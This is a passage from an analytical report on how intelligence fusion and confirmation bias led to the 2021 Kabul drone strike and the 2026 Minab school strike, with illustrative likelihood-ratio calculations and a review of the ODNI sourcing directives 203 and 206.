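The most useful addition is evidence that would differ between a real site and a staged one, such as a report from a source inside the enemy's planning staff or close observation at a time the enemy could not have predicted. If a check would expose nine of every ten staged compounds, passing it reduces the 0.05 to 0.005. This raises the ceiling on the combined ratio from 20 to 200 and the highest possible probability from 0.69 to 0.96. The compound's file contains no such check.

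## The August 2021 Kabul drone strike

Reports can support the same false conclusion even when no enemy has arranged it. On 29 August 2021, US forces watched a white Toyota Corolla drive around Kabul for about eight hours, concluded it was carrying a bomb meant for the airport, and destroyed it with a missile from a drone. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

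Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at a gate of the airport. US forces were still evacuating people there and had until 31 August to finish. A strike cell in Qatar was responsible for stopping the next attack. The team followed several threats at once through drone video and intelligence reports, and its commander had the authority to order a strike.

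### From the compound to the courtyard

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described the day's events at a press briefing on 17 September (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He said that in the 48 hours before the strike, "sensitive intelligence" indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound in Kabul. According to repeated reports, a white Corolla would play a key part in the next attack. On the morning of 29 August, US forces put as many as six Reaper drones over the compound, and at 8:52 a white Corolla drove in.

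The table lists the times McKenzie gave alongside the interpretations that he and later inquiries disclosed. The innocent explanations come mostly from *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a Just Security essay by a former US official.

| Time | What the drones showed | How analysts read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car arrives at the compound, and a man there hands over a bag | A computer bag, like the one in the airport bombing | Ahmadi's boss giving him a laptop bag |
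| 9:35–11:22 | Three men enter a building and later unload bags and jugs from the car | McKenzie did not say | A stop at the aid group's office |
| 14:00–15:47 | Several men load the trunk at the same place | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home |
| During the day | The car makes stops across the city | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | An aid worker's normal day |
| 16:51 | A man approaches the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |

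At 16:51 the car backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, the closest it had been to the airport all day. The cell fired because the car had stopped, and thought this would also reduce the risk to bystanders. The missile hit at 16:53, so the cell had about two minutes to check who was in the courtyard. It reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside.

CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that a later review of the video found a child visible two minutes before launch, whom nobody had noticed at the time. The reviewer told The New York Times that nine seconds before launch the footage showed six people, two of them children, according to Just Security. The CIA was also watching by drone, and its analysts reportedly saw signs of children, but the analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell and their warning did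 not reach it in time.

The explosion then seemed to confirm the cell's judgment. It was larger than a Hellfire missile should produce, and that day U.S. Central Command (2021) cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of explosives in the car. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous". Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

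A staff that used the explosion to judge whether its target had been a bomb would have recorded this target as a confirmed bomb. If it then used such records to set likelihood ratios or train a model, the mistake would have made jugs in a Corolla count as stronger evidence of a bomb.

### What the inquiries found

At his briefing, McKenzie presented the results of Central Command's own investigation. He called the strike a "tragic mistake" and said that the car and the people who died were unlikely to have been linked to ISIS-K. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then ordered an independent review by the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who had no direct connection to operations in Afghanistan.

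The full review is classified. The public version is a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The inspector general's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, and reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier inquiry. The team concluded that those involved sincerely believed they were facing an imminent threat. It blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of law, including the law of war. The summary does not list the execution errors.

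The inspector general said at a press conference that communication suffered partly because the teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An official familiar with the review said that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike (Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021)). The inspector general also disclosed that US forces never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence was about, saying that they "just didn't pick up" that car (The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*).

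In January 2023, The New York Times published 66 partly redacted pages of the Central Command investigation, which it had obtained by suing. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) says that the military never finished this investigation, but McKenzie had presented its conclusions in September 2021. The pages show how analysts interpreted particular observations. Common Dreams, citing the Times, reports that they thought a package contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size", but one would expect the same of a full container of water.

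The pages also show that people inside the military quickly began to doubt the result. Six of nine witnesses learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Central Command first said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. McKenzie later said that a second statement, about six hours after the strike, acknowledged the possibility.

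### What each source contributed

McKenzie said that commanders and the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, most from signals and some from people. He said some of it corroborated the drone surveillance and some conflicted with it, but he gave no examples of either.

The reports covered several possible attacks, including rockets, suicide vests and car bombs, so the figure of 60 does not mean there were 60 reasons to suspect Ahmadi's car. McKenzie did not say how many reports mentioned a Corolla, or whether those that did came from separate sources. He described no report that named Ahmadi.

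The intelligence reports therefore supported the claims that an attack was near, that ISIS-K was using a certain compound, and that a white Corolla would be involved. Everything about Ahmadi's car in particular came from the drones, which showed where it went and what people carried, but not what was in the containers. US forces had nobody on the ground to check, and McKenzie said they got no information from the Taliban.

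One report late in the morning came close to linking the two. At about the time the men were unloading bags and jugs, a source McKenzie did not identify told US forces that the leader of an ISIS-K cell in Kabul was delivering supplies. McKenzie presented the report as part of the timeline, and it must have looked like strong corroboration, because a separate source was apparently describing what the drones were showing. But as he described it, the report gave no address or vehicle. Somebody in Kabul is unloading supplies from a car at almost any time of the working day, so a drone following any driver on errands had a fair chance of producing a match.

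Before anyone interpreted Ahmadi's behaviour, the only evidence linking him to the plot was that he drove a white Corolla and that it had visited the compound. The rest of the case depended on those two facts.

### How much a white Corolla proves

Task & Purpose calls the white Corolla Afghanistan's most ubiquitous vehicle, so a match on make, model and color would add little evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one car in five in Kabul is a white Corolla and that the plotters' car certainly is one. For a car picked at random, the match then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.2, or 5.

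But the cell watched the compound and waited for a match, rather than picking a car at random. If ten ordinary cars visit in a day, the probability that at least one is a white Corolla is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. If the plotters' car is coming as well, a match is certain. A match is therefore only 1 / 0.89, or about 1.1, times as probable if the plotters are coming as if they are not, which raises a prior of 0.10 to 0.11.

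McKenzie did not say how many cars the drones saw at the compound. If fewer cars visited, the ratio would be closer to 5, but even a ratio of 5 would raise the probability only to 0.36.

The visit would have been much better evidence if the compound was the right one, but official accounts differ on whether it was. McKenzie defended the intelligence about the compound by saying that militants launched rockets from it less than 24 hours later, but later in the same briefing he said they fired from "near" it. Just Security cites Times reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. The inspector general told reporters that the intelligence itself probably did not fail, and that the failure was in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house", and then to a car.

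If the house was the wrong one, the visit also had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The reports of a planned attack could then all have been true without being evidence about Ahmadi.

### Reading later evidence in the light of the first

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret new evidence so that it does. In terms of likelihood ratios, it means failing to consider how likely the evidence would be if the belief were false. An analyst who sees men carefully loading containers knows that a bomber would do that, but he also has to ask how often people who aren't bombers do it. The inspector general made much the same point when he said the activity "could be nefarious" but "could also be very benign".

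The effect builds up over a day. Aid workers and bombers might be about equally likely to produce five of the observations in the table: the bag, the jugs, the loading, the route and the man in the courtyard. If so, each ratio is 1 and the probability stays at the prior of 0.10. But if analysts who already suspect the car treat each observation as twice as likely from a bomber, the five ratios multiply to 32, the odds go from 1:9 to 32:9, and the probability rises to 0.78. Ten such observations would raise it to 0.99. These figures are again illustrative.

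No single step in that sequence looks like a serious mistake, since a ratio of 2 is weak evidence. The error also differs from circular reporting, because each observation was new and a record of its sources would correctly trace it to a separate piece of video. But the label "explosives" also depended on the belief that this was the attackers' car. An approving officer could have discovered that dependence only if the record listed the assumptions behind each label along with the footage.

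Showing the loading footage to an analyst who had not heard about the compound or the Corolla would have been a useful test. If he had called the containers explosives, that would have been independent evidence, but if he had called them water, the officer would have learned that the explosives label came from the tip.

The drones also recorded evidence against the theory that could have broken the sequence. Ahmadi spent much of the day at an aid group's office, but the cell apparently did not know what the building was. In the example of the invented compound, the listing as a clinic had a likelihood ratio of 1/16. If knowing about the aid office had been equally strong evidence, it would have lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.18.

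McKenzie attributed the decision to the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence, the car's position, its nearness to the airport and the apparent urgency. Nearness to the airport is a good reason to decide quickly, because a mistaken delay would do more harm there. It is weak evidence of a bomb, since Ahmadi was driving home. Urgency can justify acting on a lower probability of a bomb, but it shouldn't raise the estimate of that probability.

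### Human fusion and machine fusion

None of the official accounts or the press and advocacy reports about the strike mentions an automated model that combined or scored the intelligence. McKenzie said that over the course of a day "you begin to build probabilities", but he was describing people weighing reports. The full inquiries are classified, so outsiders can't rule out that some software tool was used. On the public evidence, the error came from people combining the intelligence, not from an algorithm choosing a target.

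Software could have made a similar mistake. If analysts had entered the five observations as separate reports, with labels such as "computer bag", "explosives" and "co-conspirator", a program using Bayes' rule would have reached the same 0.78. It could not have detected that each label depended on the one before. It would also have calculated zero conflict between sources, because the only contrary evidence, the aid office, was not in the file. Its result might have looked more objective than an analyst's opinion without being better supported.

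The analysts' biased reading does not carry over so directly to automated systems. An image detector with fixed weights gives a container the same label whether or not the car is under suspicion. Its designers can also measure how often it mistakes water for explosives, which nobody can do for an anxious team three days after a bombing. But the labels stop being independent of suspicion if the designers feed earlier suspicions back into the detector, for example by lowering its threshold for vehicles already on a watch list. A language model that summarises the day from a prompt headed "suspected car bomb" could plausibly make the same mistake as the analysts, although the Kabul case is no evidence of that.

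Software could also have made the reasoning easier to reconstruct. The inspector general needed 45 days and 29 interviews to establish what had driven the decision. A system that logged each label, its author and the time would have provided some of that information immediately. It might also have let the cell's commander see what evidence remained without the compound. Most of the Kabul evidence was only hours old, so the case is less useful for understanding the problem of old records, which mattered in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

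### A unique case or a general fault

Military officials presented the strike as an exception. The inspector general called it unique among thousands of strikes and limited his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities. McKenzie rejected any parallel with planned counterterrorism strikes, in which forces have time to study a person's routine, or "pattern of life". He expected those strikes to meet a higher standard than the "reasonable certainty" that applied in Kabul. Many other US strikes required "near certainty".

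McKenzie's account of the time pressure is hard to follow. He stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours, but then told a reporter that "extreme time pressure" had ruled out further study. Both may be true, since eight hours of watching a car can be too little time to learn who drives it.

Just Security's essay argues that the method was at fault. Drone crews and analysts use techniques that the military has refined for years, and those techniques failed on an ordinary car, a bag and some water. The essay calls it hard to imagine that nobody had introduced basic safeguards long before, such as assigning someone to challenge the analysis. It also cites a 2015 attack in Afghanistan, in which a US aircrew mistook a hospital on a no-strike list for a Taliban building and killed more than 40 people. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who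 studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that investigators had made the same recommendations after earlier incidents, and that the cause was "almost always an intelligence assessment problem".

A later case gives the critics some support. In 2023, a US strike killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. More than a month later, a US official admitted the military was no longer confident it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure. The evacuation of Kabul can't explain a doubtful identification two years after it, but the public account doesn't show whether confirmation bias caused the doubtful identification.

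The critics cannot show how common the fault is either. Journalists uncovered the Kabul mistake because foreign reporters could reach the family, and Zenko notes that there is no documentary evidence for the 350 to 400 similar strikes he estimates took place in Pakistan. Which errors become known therefore depends on press access.

Officials said the main difference in planned strikes is more time to watch, but how much that time helps depends on whether someone is looking for an innocent explanation. Several days of video would probably have shown Ahmadi going to the same office every morning, and somebody might have looked up the address. But if analysts had kept reading each errand as suspicious, more video would have made them more confident.

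### What became of the recommendations

The inspector general made three recommendations for urgent strikes in cities: procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during an operation, and a review of how forces check for civilians before firing. To reduce confirmation bias, he suggested a "red team", a person in the strike cell whose job is to question the others' interpretation.

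Such a person would make the cell consider how often an innocent driver does the same things. If his questions lowered each of the five illustrative ratios from 2 to 1.2, the probability would be 0.22 instead of 0.78. He would be less help with the original error, because his only information about the compound would come from the briefing everyone else heard.

Austin endorsed the review and sent it for recommendations to McKenzie, who had publicly taken full responsibility for the strike, and to General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command. On 13 December 2021, the Pentagon's spokesman said that Austin had approved the two generals' recommendations, some of which were classified, and that none dealt with individual accountability. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*, the Pentagon announced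 no changes to targeting procedures that day. The Pentagon had promised payments and help with relocation, but by August 2022 only 11 of the 144 people it had agreed to help had moved, a lawyer for the family told the Washington Examiner.

The Department of Defense Inspector General finished a separate report that month, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). The report contains classified information, and its public page gives no findings, only directions for requesting a copy. Neither that page nor the December announcement shows whether strike cells now include a red team.

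## The February 2026 strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during an attack on the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. Unlike the strike cell in Kabul, which misread evidence that was only hours old, US analysts relied on an old label on the building that they had had years to correct.

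ProPublica reported that President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. A day later the open-source research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk strike next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have that missile. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site.

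Reported death tolls differ. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 children and 14 teachers, according to a CNN story carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more, with over 100 of the dead under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The number 168 is therefore given both as the total and as the number of children. Iran's mission to the UN used it in November for children and teachers together, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*.

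Other counts are lower. Minab's prosecutor listed 156 dead, including 120 students aged 7 to 12 and 26 teachers, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. A UN mission counted 157 and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Bloomberg wire story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. These three counts are probably nearer the truth, because they are close together and the prosecutor's is itemised. But the other two may be based on the prosecutor's list, in which case their agreement is little additional evidence.

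### A label older than the wall

The school building was once part of the base. Satellite pictures show it inside the military compound until 2013 and behind a fence with its own entrance since 2016, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *قادة أميركيون تجاهلوا تحذيرات استخباراتية قبل ضربة أصابت مدرسة في إيران*, an Arabic summary of a CNN investigation. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite imagery dates the dividing wall to the same period. A playground and sports markings appeared years before the attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which retells Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media.

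| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is inside the base | IRGC facility |
| By 2016 | A wall and a separate entrance divide school and base | IRGC facility |
| 2019 | The division is at least three years old | An analyst notes changes in a tool with no link to the target database, which still has "IRGC facility" |
| After 2019 | The site has visible signs of civilian use | Analysts look at the building several times, and nobody updates the database |
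| February 2026 | The school is open | IRGC facility, with an image that is reportedly seven years old |

Accounts differ on what the 2019 note contained. In the retelling of Bloomberg's account, the analyst identified some of the changes at the site. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a note that the building was a school. If the note mentioned only a wall, copying it into the database might not have prevented the strike, because armies also build walls inside their own bases. A note that mentioned a school should have been enough to stop it.

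The image's age alone doesn't explain the mistake either. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the image was seven years old. That dates it to about 2019, roughly three years after the wall and the entrance appeared, so it was recent enough to show both. The people who used it may have seen the wall and taken it for part of the base, or they may have used the image only to choose an aim point and had no reason to ask what the building was for.

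According to Aydogan, CNN's sources gave a different age, saying that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Both figures can be right, because a label from before the wall was built could have stayed in the record beside a picture taken afterward. Anyone who checked only the picture's date would have thought the record was at least three years more recent than it was.

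### Five groups of reviewers

According to The New Indian Express, the proposed target went through intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who develop targets and match weapons to them), legal advisers and commanders. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. The officials have not described what each group saw, but the groups' normal work suggests how approvals could accumulate without new evidence.

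Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information that the DIA had provided. Precise coordinates make a file look thorough, but they show only where the building is. Comparing them with the database they came from would not reveal the error, as with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

An imagery specialist could have added evidence by checking what the building was used for. If asked only whether the picture matched the building in the file, the specialist would have said yes. Software that ranked the site highly would have assumed it was an IRGC facility and measured how much such a facility mattered to the campaign. The legal adviser would have made the same assumption when considering whether the force could lawfully attack it. By then the commander would have had approval from four groups of specialists.

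As an illustration, at the assumed rate of 3% a year, 26 of every 100 buildings with a ten-year-old military label would have changed use. If each of the five groups checks independently and catches half of the wrong labels that reach it, fewer than one of the 26 would remain on average, and a commander could be 99% confident in any site that passed. If all five rely on the same record, they would catch none of the 26. The commander would see the same five approvals but should be only 74% confident, the same as before the review.

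Formal vetting might have broken this pattern, but it is optional. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says it is unclear whether Central Command requested vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Vetting might not have helped, because the DIA, the source of the faulty information, is one of the agencies that vote. The imagery agency would have had the best chance of finding the error, if it had examined a recent picture.

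Accounts of how confident staff were in the intelligence seem to conflict. CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform issued alerts that old records needed rechecking, and that commanders set the alerts aside. "It was obviously old info," one source told the network. But according to Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary, a Pentagon official who took part in the inquiry told Bloomberg that staff had been sure of their intelligence.

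Both accounts could be true if the alerts were very common. When a large share of a target list is out of date, an alert doesn't set one site apart from hundreds of others, and a commander in a hurry may treat every alert as a formality. The officers who cleared the alerts may also have been different people from the reviewers who felt confident. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the alerts.

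### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Washington Post figures that Military Times cites. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500, according to a Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about 460 a day over 12 days.

Staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, according to Bloomberg's sources. CNN's sources said that Trump ordered the attack before analysts had finished updating thousands of Iranian targets, and that senior Pentagon officials pressed Central Command to supply targets quickly. The Joint Chiefs recommend vetting about 20 candidates per session, so 1,000 targets would take about 50 sessions. Analysts had probably vetted many of these sites in earlier years, but an earlier approval, like an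 old label, could be out of date.

It made sense for analysts to update the records on missiles and aircraft first, since those weapons could hit back at US forces. But this left sites like the one in Minab until last.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for risks to civilians. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Across the department, the cuts came to about 90%. CNN's sources linked the strike to these cuts, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered.

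It is uncertain whether a full team would have caught the error. Ten people would have had about 100 sites each, which they might have checked in a few days if each check was a quick search of public maps and websites. One person could not have checked all 1,000. Such a search would have been very useful because the evidence would have come from outside the military's own records. In the invented compound example, a listing as a clinic lowered the probability of a command post from 0.94 to 0.50, and a school's own website is stronger evidence than an entry on a list. But the team could only have checked the sites that planners sent it.

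### The dispute over the role of AI

In a letter of 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether artificial intelligence, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. Later that month, Military Times reported that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation. Since then, anonymous officials, retired officers and Palantir have given conflicting answers.

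Bloomberg's sources give AI the largest role. They say Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. In particular, some staff had expected Maven to find outdated or inconsistent intelligence by itself. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. The New Indian Express, retelling Bloomberg's reporting, cautions that no available evidence establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. These two versions don't necessarily conflict, because Maven could have recommended the target without deciding to attack it.

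Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, pointing to stale data that people had curated and fed to Maven. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that, as of March, investigators still had to establish why someone used outdated information and who failed to verify it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that the missile was almost certainly aimed at specified coordinates. He has no inside knowledge of the strike, but his view fits the other accounts, none of which involves image-recognition software mistaking a school for a base.

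David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said that humans keep final authority over what to attack. That is probably true, but it leaves the main question open, because a person can approve a target and still rely on software to check it.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Its defence on the data is good, because the DIA supplied the information and the building's use had changed by 2016, before Project Maven began in 2017. The IRGC's navy was also a top target of the US strikes, so planners would probably have listed the base even without Maven.

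The claim about over-reliance is harder for the company to dismiss, although it is a claim about users. Staff who believed that Maven compared old labels with newer evidence would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a label was still correct. If Maven ran no such check, the absence of a warning had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence either way. The people who trusted it made a human error, as Semafor's sources say, but they could not have made it without the software. No public account covers what users were taught in training about the checks that Maven did not make.

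It is also unclear how many of the targets came from software. The Washington Post, as summarised by Military Times, counted hundreds of sets of coordinates from Maven in the first 24 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Military Times, the model also ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications. If it drafted one for Minab, the draft would have restated the database label as legal reasoning, which a hurried reader could have mistaken for a separate assessment.

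### What the reviewers could see

Nobody has published the Minab nomination or described what it looked like on a screen. The public record doesn't show whether the file contained only the label and the old image, or whether it also contained intercepts, a model's score or a machine-written summary that seemed to support the label. It is also unclear whether a planner or Maven first proposed the site.

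The alerts CNN described mean that at least some people could see that a record was old. CNN's sources said the alerts appeared in the target-development platform, and it is unclear whether reviewers working in Maven also saw them. An alert could have referred to the age of the label, the picture or the last review, which may all have had different dates. If a senior officer's approval cleared the alert, everyone who opened the file afterwards may have seen a record with no warning.

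The 2019 note is a clearer case because it was in a separate tool. A reviewer who opened every document linked to the database entry would still have missed it. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

### New checks in Maven

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for facts that would disqualify a target. Some staff had thought they already had such a check. Its usefulness depends on which sources it can read. If it reads only the target database, it will find the old label and nothing to contradict it. To catch a case like Minab, it would need access to the tool that held the analyst's note, to recent images, or to public information about the school.

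Some targeting experts favour automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging mismatches for a person to examine. Public maps are useful because they don't copy the military's records. An enemy who knew about the check could list a headquarters as a school, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look rather than automatically rule out the target.

### The unpublished report

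OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the formal investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent in July, an official said investigators had given Central Command their findings in April, and attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. But by early July the Pentagon had not requested a review of the intelligence side, where the oldest of those failures occurred.

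Cooper gave Congress another explanation, saying that the school stood on an active IRGC missile base, according to Anadolu's *ABD, İran'daki okul saldırısında istihbaratın uyarılarını dikkate almadı* (2026). The wall and the separate entrance count against this, and other accounts describe the neighbouring site as a naval facility. Common Dreams reported that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, challenged Cooper in May about the strike.

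In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to demand answers about civilian casualties in Iran. A week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful".

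Both chambers put demands for the report into their versions of the annual defence policy bill. The House version requires the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days don't start while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing, and a report to a committee need not become public. According to Stassis (2026), *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, the Senate version would restrict Hegseth's travel spending until the department releases information on the strikes. That would put pressure on him from the day the bill became law.

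Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Smith promised "vigorous oversight" of the department, according to AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. London Business News' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’*, citing NBC News, reported that Republicans wanted to remove the travel restriction before the new Congress took over. In early December the bill was still in final negotiations, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, and there was no sign that the Pentagon had released its findings on Minab.

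## Sourcing standards and whether they reach target nominations

The "IRGC facility" label on the Minab school came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose analysts work under sourcing directives issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 covers how analysts cite and describe their sources. Together they call for most of the information that fusion hides from an approving officer. But they apply to intelligence products, and a target nomination may not count as one.

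Both directives date from January 2015, when they replaced versions from 2007. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed no newer version of either in July 2026. The official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both in April 2026, with a notice that all intelligence community policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". Technical amendments to Directive 203 cover annual training and the official who hears complaints about bias. *Senate Report 119-51* describes a proposed change that would add instruction on avoiding political bias to that training.

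### What analysts must disclose

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for how analysts should work. Analysts should separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. In Kabul, that would have meant stating "men loaded containers" separately from "the containers held explosives". Analysts should also state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and assess plausible alternative explanations, such as an aid worker running errands.

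A single score merges how likely a claim is with how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for that estimate. The directive separates the two and defines seven bands of likelihood. The compound's 0.94 is "very likely", which covers 80% to 95%. The two compounds at 0.50, one with a single report and the other with strong evidence on both sides, would both be labeled "roughly even chance", but the analyst would have to explain the uncertainty, and the explanations would differ.

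It is unclear how closely analysts follow this. An analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework for expressing probability. The analyst finds the framework restrictive and cumbersome. This is one person's experience and may not be representative.

Directive 206 covers the sources themselves. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* sets out four elements.

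| Element | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | Required | A numbered endnote with the source's originator, an identifier for finding it, its date of issue and its classification |
| Source descriptor | Required, in the text or the endnote | A short account of what affects the source's quality, such as access, motive, possible deception and age |
| Source summary statement | "Strongly encouraged" | The strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which matter most, and which corroborate or conflict |
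| Appended reference citation | Optional | Related material that did not affect the conclusion |

An analyst must cite a source whenever a specific judgement depends on it. The citation should point to the most original source in a usable form, such as the neighbour's report on the compound rather than a daily summary that repeats it. But the required date is the date of issue, which for the compound's image detection is last month, although the picture is seven years old. The descriptor should make this gap clear, because the directive calls for a descriptor when information is much older than the document containing it.

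An officer would use the source summary statement to find out which report the conclusion depends on and whether the reports are independent, but analysts may leave the statement out.

### A source summary for the compound

A fused score might reach the officer as "Command post: 0.94". An analyst following Directive 206 in full could write this instead, assuming he knew that the neighbour's information came from the man on the telephone:

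> The compound is likely a command post. This judgement depends mainly on one intercept from this week, in which a man at the compound passes on orders. A human source also calls the site a headquarters, but he heard this from the same man, so his report does not corroborate the intercept. The software score uses the intercept and our own earlier database entry, so it adds no independent evidence. A satellite picture showing military vehicles and antennas is separate evidence, but it is seven years old and we have no newer one. No source has described the inside of the building.

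The word "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 80%. The intercept's likelihood ratio of 6 and the old picture's ratio of 2.6 give a probability of 63%, which is within that range.

Replacing 0.94 with 0.63 would correct the estimate, but the officer still wouldn't know what to do next. He can see from the passage that a new picture would test the claim, that another report from the same neighbour would not, and that little of the case would remain if analysts had the wrong speaker or building.

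The summary can be no more accurate than the analyst's knowledge of the sources. If an allied service had left out how the neighbour knew, the analyst could have complied with the directive while writing in good faith that a human source corroborated the intercept. The directive would do more against vague wording. A proper summary would have replaced the phrase "multiple sensitive sources" in the 2002 Iraq estimate with a statement that nearly all the reports came from Curveball.

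### Which parts of a target file the directive covers

Directive 206 defines a disseminated analytic product as one that an intelligence agency's analysts create, that the agency reviews or validates, and that it distributes to consumers outside the agency. Examples include assessments, compilations and databases. But the directive's requirements bind only "covered" products, which convey analytic assessments based mainly on intelligence, diplomatic reports or public information, and belong to a type that an agency has put forward for a central list. The directive doesn't reproduce the list, so an outsider can check an item against the definition but can't confirm that an agency put its type forward.

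| Item | Does it fit the definition? | Does Directive 206 bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| DIA written assessment of the compound | Yes | Probably |
| DIA database entry for the compound | Yes, since the definition includes databases | Only if the DIA designated the database |
| Target folder that an intelligence agency compiles for a command | Probably | Only if the agency designated such folders |
| Target folder that a combatant command compiles | Probably not | Probably not |
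| Nomination that software generates for a command's staff | Probably not | Probably not |

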